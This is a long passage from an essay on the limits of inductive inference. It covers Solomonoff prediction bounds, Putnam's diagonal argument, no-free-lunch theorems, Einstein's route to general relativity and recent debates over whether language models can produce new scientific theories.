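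expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Hutter sets out the reasoning in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The true process has a weight of about 2^−K in the average, so the predictor assigns any data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true process assigns them. The logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one is therefore at most K bits, or K × ln 2 in natural logarithms. This logarithm is a sum of one term per digit, and the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The squared error at each step is at most half the divergence, which gives the factor of one half. The figures below leave out a machine-dependent constant that a more careful version adds.

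For a process with K = 1,000, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. Each predicted probability that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the squared error, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700. In a sequence of a billion digits, this is less than 0.004% of the predictions. The bound holds even though the predictor starts out knowing only that some program describes the process.

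The bound guarantees almost nothing about the first 10,000 digits, though, since it allows an error above 0.1 on each of them, or an error of 0.5 on each of the first 1,386. Hutter therefore describes the result as justifying the method for "long sequences of low complexity". The actual errors may be much smaller than the bound. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that even someone who knows the program behind a sequence cannot be sure that no shorter program produces it, so nobody can calculate the best value for the bound.

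If the process involves no chance, we can also bound the number of wrong guesses. Someone who always guesses the more probable digit loses at least one bit with each mistake and at most K bits in total, so with K = 1,000 she makes at most 1,000 mistakes. We cannot tell from the theorem when they will happen. For example, a short program can describe a million ones followed by zeros, but the predictor will be confidently wrong when the zeros begin.

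K must also cover how the world produces the data. To predict a video of a falling apple, a program has to specify the law of gravity, the scene, the lighting, the camera and how the camera turns the scene into digits. Everything besides the law may need a far longer description than the law itself. If the whole description takes one megabyte, or eight million bits, the bound allows about 277 million steps with an error above 0.1.

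### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so K changes by at most the length of the translator. If the translator takes 500 bits, a process with K = 1,000 on one machine has at most K = 1,500 on the other, and the bound rises from 347 to at most 520. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine.

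In the short run, the choice of machine can matter more than the data. In the table above, suppose we switch to a machine on which "print 0101, then 1 forever" takes 5 bits and "repeat 01" takes 9. The probability that the next digit is 0 falls from 94% to 11%, although the data and the method are the same. For any particular sequence, someone could design a machine that prints it with a single short instruction. Sterkenburg observes that if we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, its complexities on two machines can differ by any amount.

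Choosing a machine therefore means choosing a prior. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, as many people have hoped it would. This is because the guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every hypothesis on the list some weight, regardless of the order of the weights. Any prior over an infinite list must also favour some hypotheses over nearly all the rest, since at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. The theorem doesn't establish that the favoured ones should be those a human programmer would find simple.

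### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, for a reason that applies well beyond this method. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Putnam required an ideal learning machine to be computable and to eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate. He proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

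For any program that predicts binary sequences, a computer can generate a sequence that the program predicts no better than chance. The computer runs the program before each digit to find the probability it gives to a 1, then makes the digit 0 if that probability is above 50% and 1 otherwise. The program never gives the correct digit a probability above 50%, so its log loss is at least one bit per digit.

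A simple predictor might use only how often 1 has come up. After n digits, it gives a 1 the probability (number of ones + 1) / (n + 2). The sequence that defeats it always continues with the digit the predictor gives the lower probability, or with 1 if the two are equal. The probability of a 1 begins at 1/2, so the first digit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second digit is 0, which brings it back to 1/2 and makes the third digit 1. The resulting sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. A predictor that also checks for alternating digits can predict this sequence, but another sequence will defeat it. The program for that other sequence needs little more than a copy of the predictor.

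Solomonoff induction detects every computable pattern, so it must be uncomputable. It cannot be computed because some programs run on without printing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually print another digit. If someone ran all the programs for longer and longer, her estimate of the next probability would converge to the right value. But Sterkenburg points out that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, so she cannot know when to stop. If she follows a computable rule for stopping, her whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction then produces a computable pattern that it fails to detect.

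Solomonoff claims in the abstract of *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) that the incomputability of algorithmic probability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", since we can use computable approximations. Neth replies in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these approximations lose the guarantee of convergence, so two approximations based on different machines may keep giving different predictions however much data they receive. Using approximations to get around incomputability therefore means giving up the argument that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run.

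Putnam thought that scientists could escape his argument by proposing hypotheses and testing them. Suppose they always accept the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* rejects this defence, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues. The scientists' rule is computable only if we leave out the process that supplies the hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing programs that run forever on some inputs, so a source that supplied all the computable hypotheses and nothing else would be uncomputable. A Bayesian with access to the same source would also converge to the truth. Putnam's theorem therefore doesn't show that conjecture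 and refutation, the method Popper's followers favour, is better than conditioning.

The theorem limits every reasoner whose thinking a computer could reproduce, which may well include people, but it gives no reason to expect that nature will produce the sequences such a reasoner fails to predict. Nature might produce sequences that no computer could generate, in which case the truth would be missing even from Solomonoff's list. Sterkenburg notes that the bound on total loss would still hold, because it applies to every sequence, computable or not. The predictor would still do nearly as well as any given program on the list, at least by the logarithmic score. Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations show that a predictor can do well on that score and poorly on squared error.

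### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a set of *no-free-lunch theorems*. In their best-known form, they establish that every learning algorithm has the same average error on unseen cases if all the ways those cases could turn out are given equal weight. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he leaves out cases the algorithm has already seen because repeating them correctly is usually of no interest.

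Half of the possible continuations of the binary sequence 0101 begin with 0 and half begin with 1. If every continuation is equally likely, someone who continues the pattern, someone who always predicts the opposite, and someone who tosses a coin will each be right half the time. More data will not help, because the continuations stay equally likely whatever came before.

Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that real problems do not come from a distribution that gives every sequence equal weight. Using that distribution as a prior is itself an assumption, one that makes learning impossible and leads to false predictions. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Under this prior, large files should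 almost never compress to half their size, but ordinary text files routinely do. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simple patterns is enough for learning when the data are simple.

I don't see how to turn this reply into a proof. The evidence that the world has structure comes from the past, so expecting the same structure tomorrow is itself an inductive inference. The philosopher Colin Howson, whom Sterkenburg discusses, holds that a Bayesian's assumptions about induction enter through the prior, and that the theory cannot justify them. The no-free-lunch theorems support this view, but not the stronger claim that all priors are equally good in our world.

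Sterkenburg applies the same caution to neural networks, which are computer models with many adjustable numbers. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues set these numbers at random and recorded which yes-or-no functions the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common file-compression method, came up far more often than others. The researchers suggested a connection with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but thinks it identifies one particular bias, which suits only some kinds of data, and that the useful next step is to find out which kinds.

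### Being certain of success

A Bayesian must expect her own prior to succeed, even if no prior is guaranteed to. Belot (2013) objects in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this requires a kind of arrogance. David Freedman proved that, when someone estimates the chances of the outcomes of a repeated random process, her prior gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses on which she would fail to converge to the truth, though that set may still be enormous. For example, someone who is certain from the outset that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that she will converge to the truth, but she will do so only if she is already right.

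With an ordinary coin this does little harm, since anyone whose prior gives some probability to every range of possible biases will converge on the true bias, whatever it is. Belot's harder case concerns a sequence of binary digits revealed one at a time. The reasoner must decide whether the digits eventually repeat in a cycle, that is, whether they represent a rational number. She again gives probability 1 to getting this right in the long run.

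Now suppose an opponent chooses the digits. He prints zeros until she becomes confident that the sequence repeats, then switches to digits without a cycle until she becomes confident that it does not, and then goes back to zeros. If she is open-minded enough to respond to both kinds of evidence, he can keep her changing her mind forever. Belot shows that for open-minded reasoners the sequences that cause failure are "typical" in a technical sense from topology. Roughly, if two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the second player can ensure that the reasoner fails on it, whatever the first player does.

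This is less serious than the word "typical" suggests, because a typical sequence in this sense need not be a probable one. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but such sequences are topologically rare. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of Belot's concern disappears if we consider a very large but finite number of observations instead of an infinite one. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence is typical even in the topological sense for several natural classes of problem, but atypical for some more complicated ones.

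Belot's objection still seems right about what confidence can show. Ann and Ben are each certain they will eventually learn the coin's bias, but an onlooker can't tell from their certainty who will learn it sooner. To find out, the onlooker has to compare their priors with the coin's actual bias.

### The advantage of a better prior

The theorems about Solomonoff induction limit how far it can fall behind another predictor, but a reasoner whose prior happens to suit the problem can still do better than it. They therefore support a weaker claim than the one in *That Alien Message*, where Yudkowsky treats Solomonoff induction as the theoretical limit on how much anyone could extract from data. If a program of L bits can reproduce the reasoner's predictions, her total loss can be lower than Solomonoff induction's by at most about L bits. This limit is tight when L is small, but if her shortest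 program is a billion bits long, it barely constrains how the two will compare on an ordinary set of data.

Suppose a specialist gives the true process a prior of 2^−20, while the general-purpose prior gives it 2^−1,000. By the same calculation as before, the specialist should expect at most about 700 steps with an error above 0.1, compared with 34,700 for the general-purpose reasoner. This difference is negligible over a billion digits, but within the first few thousand, the specialist may have finished learning while the other reasoner still has no guarantee of accuracy. Both condition on the same data with the same rule, so the advantage comes from the specialist's prior, and Bayes' theorem doesn't limit how good that prior can be.

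Part of a specialist's lead over the general-purpose predictor may come from evidence she received earlier. The posterior from one set of data serves as the prior for the next, so a physicist who needs only a few measurements to choose between theories is also drawing on centuries of other people's measurements. A specialist may also, as Einstein did, rule out most possible laws by insisting on a few general constraints, which leaves more probability for the rest. If the constraints are wrong, though, she is worse off than someone who never adopted them. If she gave the truth a prior of 2^−5,000, she would have a weaker guarantee than the general-purpose predictor.

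She can limit this risk by putting half her prior weight on the specialist's view and half on the general-purpose one. Her total loss will then be at most one bit more than that of whichever does better. With equal weights on a thousand rival priors, her loss would be at most about ten bits more than that of the best one. This works only for priors that someone has already written down and that she can calculate with.

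## Where new hypotheses come from

A reasoner can assign prior probabilities only to hypotheses that someone has already formulated, and conditioning never adds new ones. The woman who considered only a fair coin and a 90% coin could have listed every possible bias in advance, but nobody in 1800 could have listed every possible theory of gravity, because some of them rely on geometry that mathematicians had not yet invented.

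The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. He collected cases in which scientists accepted the best theory they had, although the same evidence also supported a later theory that none of them had thought of. An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction avoids the problem for computable hypotheses because she considers all of them from the start. Any other reasoner needs a way to add new hypotheses later.

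### Making room for a new hypothesis

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the theories one has thought of is true. Suppose a doctor gives a feverish patient a 60% chance of flu, a 30% chance of a cold and a 10% chance of something else. She then reads about a new virus and moves six percentage points from the reserve to it. Flu and cold keep their probabilities, and 4% remains for causes she hasn't thought of.

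The arithmetic is easy, but she had no basis for the 10% and, as with the 600 heads, has no likelihoods to update it with.

When observations repeat, a reasoner can estimate the size of the reserve. Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good found that the chance of meeting something new is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has been seen only once. A naturalist who has caught 200 beetles, 30 of them the only members of their species in her collection, should expect about a 15% chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species. This works because the beetles all come from the same wood. Fundamental theories of physics are too few and too unlike one another to count this way.

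In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that doesn't require setting aside probability for unknown hypotheses in advance. Suppose the doctor had thought only of flu, with probability two thirds, and a cold, with probability one third. When she learns of the virus and gives it 10%, she should reduce the other two probabilities proportionally, to 60% and 30%, so that flu stays twice as likely as a cold. Karni and Vierø called this *reverse Bayesianism* because conditioning undoes it. If a laboratory rules out the virus, she returns to two thirds and one third.

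Their rule doesn't specify how much probability the new hypothesis should get, and the philosopher Anna Mahtani has argued that the ratios between the old hypotheses should sometimes change. For example, the doctor may have taken her two-to-one ratio between flu and colds from last winter's records, and the virus may cause the same aches she used to identify flu. Some of the patients she recorded as having flu then probably had the virus, so the probability of flu should fall by a larger proportion than the probability of colds.

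A third approach is to recalculate. The woman with the coin thinks of a 60% bias only after seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. She decides she would have given it a prior of one in a million, then applies the evidence she already has. Those tosses favour the new hypothesis over a fair coin by 29 bits, so the odds come to about 550 to 1.

The prior is the weak point because she has to choose it as though she had not seen the data that gave her the idea. The hypothesis that this coin had to produce this exact sequence fits the data 1,000 bits better than the fair-coin hypothesis. But it is one of 2^1000 hypotheses of the same kind, so its prior should be at most about 2^−1000, which cancels the gain. None of these rules helps her think of the 60% coin.

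### The search argument

Yudkowsky argues in *Faster Than Science* that thinking of the right hypothesis takes most of the work, and that Bayesian arithmetic can measure how much. Suppose the truth is one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) equations that someone can specify in 32 bits. If they are all equally likely at first, it takes about 32 bits of evidence to make the true one as likely as all the others combined.

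| Probability of the true equation | Odds | Bits of evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 to 4.3 billion | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 28.8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 32.0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 34.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 35.2 |

Raising a hypothesis from nowhere to 10% probability takes 28.8 bits of evidence, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes only 6.3 more. A physicist who can pick out the right equation as a serious candidate therefore already has about four fifths of the evidence needed to be 90% sure of it. In the usual picture of science, by contrast, the idea is a guess and the knowledge comes from the experiment. Yudkowsky imagines a scientist who takes her hypotheses from a Ouija board steered by the digits of pi. If the hypotheses kept passing their tests, she would have broken no rule of scientific method, but Bayesians would have to conclude that something was badly wrong with their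 own beliefs.

The calculation is correct for a single reasoner with equal priors. A simplicity prior would shorten the search for a short equation and lengthen it for a long one. The more serious gap is that the calculation leaves out the effect of having many reasoners. If 1,000 physicists each propose a different equation, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, there is about a 10% chance that one of them is. Each needed only 18.7 bits to reach that 1 in 10,000 chance. The physicist who turns out to be right was no better informed than the other 999, though in hindsight she seems to have known something.

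Yudkowsky acknowledges this selection effect in *Einstein's Speed*, but doubts that it can account for Einstein's several successes in a row. Only a few people were working on relativistic theories of gravity around 1912, which also supports Yudkowsky's view. With half a dozen competitors, the correction for selection is less than three bits.

### Einstein's path to general relativity

In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein learned what physical laws are like from the known ones, then worked out what a law of gravity would have to be like to match them. He first insisted that a person in a closed room cannot detect the room's speed, which led to special relativity in 1905. He then extended this requirement to acceleration. Because inertial mass (a body's resistance to a push) always equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it), gravity could be a form of inertia, with planets following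 the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. The new law also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy. Einstein learned the mathematics of curvature, wrote down the simplest theory with these properties, and derived Mercury's orbit from it.

Yudkowsky counts this as ordinary Bayesian inference over a wider body of data. He also claims that Einstein completed the whole chain "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct him.

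The historical record contradicts that last claim. *LLMs can't jump*, by the AI researcher Zahavy (2026), recounts the history, drawing on the work of the historian John Norton. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that someone falling freely feels no gravity, and by 1912 he had a theory of static gravitational fields, which do not change with time. He then turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who identified the right measure of curvature and came very close to the final equations. Grossmann tested whether they reduced to Newton's law where gravity is weak, and wrongly concluded that they did not, because he and Einstein had made incorrect assumptions about static fields. They abandoned the correct approach and in 1913 published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("sketch"), with ten equations that had no clear geometric meaning.

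That same year Einstein and another friend, the engineer Michele Besso, calculated Mercury's orbit from the new theory. Newton's theory left a drift of about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, and the *Entwurf* accounted for only 18. Einstein kept the theory anyway, and in March 1914 he wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted it, whether or not observations of the coming solar eclipse succeeded. The theory was wrong. It predicted only half the bending of starlight that astronomers later measured, but war broke out before the eclipse expedition could take its photographs.

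By the autumn of 1915 Einstein had found three faults in his 1913 theory. It still failed to explain Mercury's orbit, it could not handle rotation as he had believed, and his argument that its equations were the only possible ones was flawed. He went back to the kind of equations he had rejected and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The one of 18 November derived the full 43 seconds. He completed the equations a week later by adding a term that vanishes in empty space, where Mercury moves. The orbit therefore gave no evidence for or against the term, and he added it on theoretical grounds. Historians still disagree about how he returned to these equations. Norton mainly credits mathematical reasoning, while Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that Einstein rebuilt the physics of the 1913 theory piece by piece.

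The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the detour in a comment on *Einstein's Speed*, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Much of the account still holds. We can use made-up but reasonable numbers to estimate how little the Mercury measurement alone could have narrowed the choice of theories. Suppose a wrong theory's prediction might fall anywhere from 0 to 100 seconds of arc, and the measured value is accurate to within 5 either way. A wrong theory then matches one time in ten, so a match provides 3.3 bits of evidence. That would raise a theory's probability from 10% to 53%, but one of four billion equally likely equations would still be extremely unlikely. Something else had already shortened the list, most likely the reasoning from other laws.

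That reasoning also drew on far more data than the single anomaly. By Zahavy's figures, Newton had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within one part in a thousand, and Eötvös to within one part in a billion. If a theory allows their ratio to take any value between 0 and 2, Eötvös's result counts against it by about 30 bits. The result therefore greatly narrows the choice of new theories, but it hardly counts against a Newtonian theory that adds the equality as an extra law.

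But the principles allowed more than one theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a rival theory that also made all bodies fall alike and reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it could also be written in a geometric form that holds in any coordinates. It predicted that the Sun would not bend starlight and that Mercury's orbit would drift slightly backwards. Physicists needed observations to choose between Nordström's theory and Einstein's.

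The claim about confidence is the weakest. Asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse had gone against him, Einstein replied that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this reply by arguing that anyone who can find the right theory must already have nearly enough evidence to be sure of it. This search argument applies only to people who have found the right theory, and theorists can't tell from how sure they feel whether they have. Einstein was just as sure in March 1914 of an earlier theory of gravity that he later abandoned.

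### Conjecture and inference

Popper denied that there is any logical method for having new ideas. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations, so no one can derive a single theory from the observations. People also need some theory or problem before they know what to observe. On his view, theories begin as guesses, and people then use logic to derive their consequences and try to refute them. Deutsch adds that people make new guesses by varying and combining existing ideas, and that criticism removes most of them long before anyone runs an experiment.

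Many physicists describe physics in similar terms. *On the Nature of Science* denies that induction could have produced general relativity, or even the structure of benzene. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) present Einstein's route as the "Popperian ideal". They say he started from abstract principles, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for confirmation, rather than building the theory from data about Mercury. That is true of his 1907 idea, but by 1915 Mercury was one of his reasons for giving up his earlier *Entwurf* theory.

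A Bayesian can accept all of this as a description of what scientists do and still apply the search argument. If people guess the right equation out of billions more often than chance allows, their guesses must depend somehow on what is true. Those guesses have to supply the same number of bits even if we call them conjectures. Popperians can answer that criticism supplies the bits. Einstein discarded candidates that conflicted with special relativity, energy conservation or Newton's law at low speeds. Each of those conflicts rests on earlier observation, so the two sides differ less on this point than their different terms make it seem.

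They do disagree about whether there was ever a list to search. The 32-bit calculation assumes a fixed space of equations, but scientists sometimes change the space. The law of gravity fits on one line in the language of curvature that Grossmann taught Einstein, but takes ten long equations in ordinary coordinates. Inventing a new language makes some very long hypotheses short, which has the same effect as switching machines in Solomonoff induction. Bayes' theorem doesn't specify which language to invent. The Bayesian accounts measure how much selection a discovery required, and the Popperian ones describe how people select, but neither gives a procedure for a person or computer to follow. No known theorem limits how good such a procedure could be, apart from Putnam's proof that no computable one can find every computable pattern.

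### Models trained on old texts

One way to test whether a machine can produce a new theory is to give it only what people knew before a past discovery. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed judging AI systems by whether they can reproduce celebrated human discoveries. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

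Such a test is hard to run fairly. The training text must exclude everything written after the discovery, including later prefaces and misdated scans. Someone also has to pose the problem, and a prompt that asks about falling lifts gives away Einstein's idea of 1907, while one that merely asks for better physics may give the model too little to work on. Einstein could also look up measurements and ask astronomers for more, so the testers would have to supply measurements when the model requests them.

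Several groups have built suitable models. mhla's *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English books and newspapers printed before 1905. A related model, GPT-1900, has an earlier cut-off. GPT-1905's training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. Its published results cover text prediction, at 0.787 bits per byte, but not physics. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another such model and cites a larger one, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1930.

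The main difficulty is the amount of training text. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, and far less digitised text survives from before 1911. If a small model fails to find relativity, the cause may be weak reasoning rather than its lack of later knowledge.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments. The first tested whether a model of only 110 million parameters, trained on a controlled set of texts about Earth-centred astronomy, would move towards a Sun-centred system. The model produced phrases about a moving Earth, but these were local recombinations of words and not part of a consistent picture. The second experiment took Qwen, a large modern model, and trained it further on old texts. Qwen became vaguer and more speculative, like scholastic writers, but did not adopt a stable cosmology. It had already been trained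 on plenty of premodern astronomy, so the researchers could not be sure what their own texts had added.

Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters two candidate theories at a time and asked which one reinterpreted the existing physics. The named condition used the real terms. The blind condition used invented names and included statistics on how well each candidate fitted the data. The bare condition left out both the names and the statistics. The researchers asked each question twelve times, and guessing would score 50%.

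| Episode | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than chance when it could not. Relativity is only an apparent exception, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the variables are called. The model is small by current standards, and a stronger one might do better on the disguised cases. The result still shows how easily a recalled answer about a famous discovery can be mistaken for reasoning. Judging between two finished candidates is also a much smaller task than proposing one, since it takes only a single bit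 in the terms of the search argument.

### Whether language models can make the jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that no language model of the current type could pass Hassabis's test. He builds on a diagram Einstein drew in a letter, in which an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms and logic leads from the axioms to predictions. He grants that language models are good at induction, which he defines as finding patterns in data, and are becoming good at deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and might have found Grossmann's mistake by testing which assumptions to drop.

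Zahavy argues that models lack *abduction*, the ability to invent an explanation for something surprising. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, and astronomers explained Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein got his axioms by imagining what it feels like to fall. He concludes that a machine would need a *world model*, a simulated environment in which it can act and see what happens.

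*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample. He proposed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, in response to a formal contradiction that he could address without bodily experience. Relativity is also a partial counterexample. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which special relativity forbids, and Zahavy accepts that a model searching the literature might notice such a conflict. A contradiction in existing theories can prompt a search for a new hypothesis even when their predictions closely match the data.

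Other replies question whether the gap is as clear as he makes it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls his limit debatable now that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the dispute testable by dividing a jump into four steps. It uses problems whose constraints rule out the answer a model would naturally give and leave exactly one correct structure. Models sometimes overrode their default answer and found the correct structure, which covers the first two steps. The last two steps are defined but have not yet been tested.

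Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and they find AI examples of the first two but none of the third. In their view, a large enough search will always turn up something new, but it is hard to judge which new idea is worth years of effort. Physicists seldom write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards whatever most experts would say, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. This diagnosis fits the search argument better than Zahavy's does, since it attributes the difficulty to selecting ideas rather than producing them.

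Recent AI results in physics mostly come from applying known methods. Physicists gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems that called for such methods, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. In several cases the physicists marked its answer wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for a differential equation to match a given curve and was worded in a way that left the answer ambiguous.

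In early 2026, a model did supply the idea. The physicist Andrew Strominger and three colleagues were stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The group then spent a week checking the proof by hand. Strominger said they might have found the trick the next day, or never. He had picked the problem because he could state it precisely, so the model didn't have to come up with the question.

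*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) investigates where such guesses come from. It defines a discovery as a model's exact recovery of a finding from after its training cut-off. Raising the share of *monofacts*, facts that appear only once, in the training data led to more discoveries. This may be because, as with the beetles, a well-calibrated learner that sees many facts only once should expect many more that it has not yet seen, and give them some probability. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. However, a model that gives probability to unseen statements will also assert false ones, so someone still has to separate the true from the false.

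### The quantum gravity preprint

In November 2026 the OpenAI physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, an 83-page proposal for combining gravity with quantum mechanics. He had worked on it for months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. A theory of quantum gravity would belong to Shalyt and colleagues' third class, in which they had found no AI discovery.

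The preprint is about *causal diamonds*, regions of spacetime containing every point a signal can reach on its way from one event to a later one. It argues that a large diamond with a fixed maximum size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and that area therefore comes in discrete steps. From this it derives the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, in which entropy is proportional to the area of the horizon. It also obtains a small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method, and recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction.

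Physicists already had all of these formulas. Recovering them does test the theory, since a wrong theory would probably have failed, but the test has the same weakness as any fit to known results, because the people building the theory knew what it had to produce. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* notes that the theory covers only empty space without matter, that it is unclear whether it makes any measurable prediction that would distinguish it from rival theories, and that independent physicists have not yet checked it.

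IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) collected early reactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Chandrasekaran's persistence. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems he blamed on the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt".

Oppenheim had examined a similar claim in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). The main idea of a published paper had come from GPT-5, and he found that physicists had settled its question 35 years earlier and that its answer was wrong. Woit was more welcoming to a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI. According to Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig proposed the strategy himself, refined it with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and let the model lead the proof. Chandrasekaran's work seems closer to Craig's. РБК-Україна describes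 the model's part as calculation and help with proofs, so the founding idea would be Chandrasekaran's own. If so, his preprint is weak evidence that a machine can produce a new theory, even if the theory turns out to be right.

In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a theoretical physicist who helps train AI models wrote that physics already has several mathematically developed theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lacks the observations to choose between them. An AI could add another theory, perhaps a better one, but testing it would still require data that nobody has collected.

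## How much a given set of data can reveal

Telling whether a question remains open for lack of data or lack of analysis requires a measure of how much anyone could learn from the data. The American mathematician Claude Shannon supplied one in 1948, when he founded information theory.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity X before she observes it. If she gives each possible value x the probability p(x), then

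H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.97 bits. In the screening example, where 1% of women have cancer, the doctor is already almost sure that a patient is healthy, so her uncertainty about that patient is 0.081 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which some data Y reduce that uncertainty:

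I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains after she has seen Y. A negative mammogram leaves the doctor with 0.012 bits, while a positive one leaves her with 0.44 bits, more than she started with, because a 9.2% chance of cancer is closer to even odds than a 1% chance is. Weighting the two results by how often they occur gives an average of 0.055 bits, so the test provides about 0.026 bits of information about cancer, a third of her initial uncertainty. The 3.3 bits of evidence in a positive mammogram measure how far that one result shifts the odds, while mutual information averages the change in uncertainty over every possible result.

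If the doctor has already felt a lump and starts from a probability of 20%, the same test provides 0.37 bits, fourteen times as much. The information a set of data provides therefore depends on the question and on what the reasoner already believes.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the data, so the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit on average. Mutual information can also be far smaller than the size of the file that holds the data. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera taking a picture in a dark room with the lens cap on. The picture would be hardly more informative than one from a Game Boy camera.

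In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky says that a binary digit conveys nothing about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. Strictly, this is true only if the two are independent, which is a stronger condition. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with it, but learning the square gives 0.92 bits of information about the number.

### Three inequalities

The *data processing inequality* applies when someone calculates Z from Y without any further access to X. It says that

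I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

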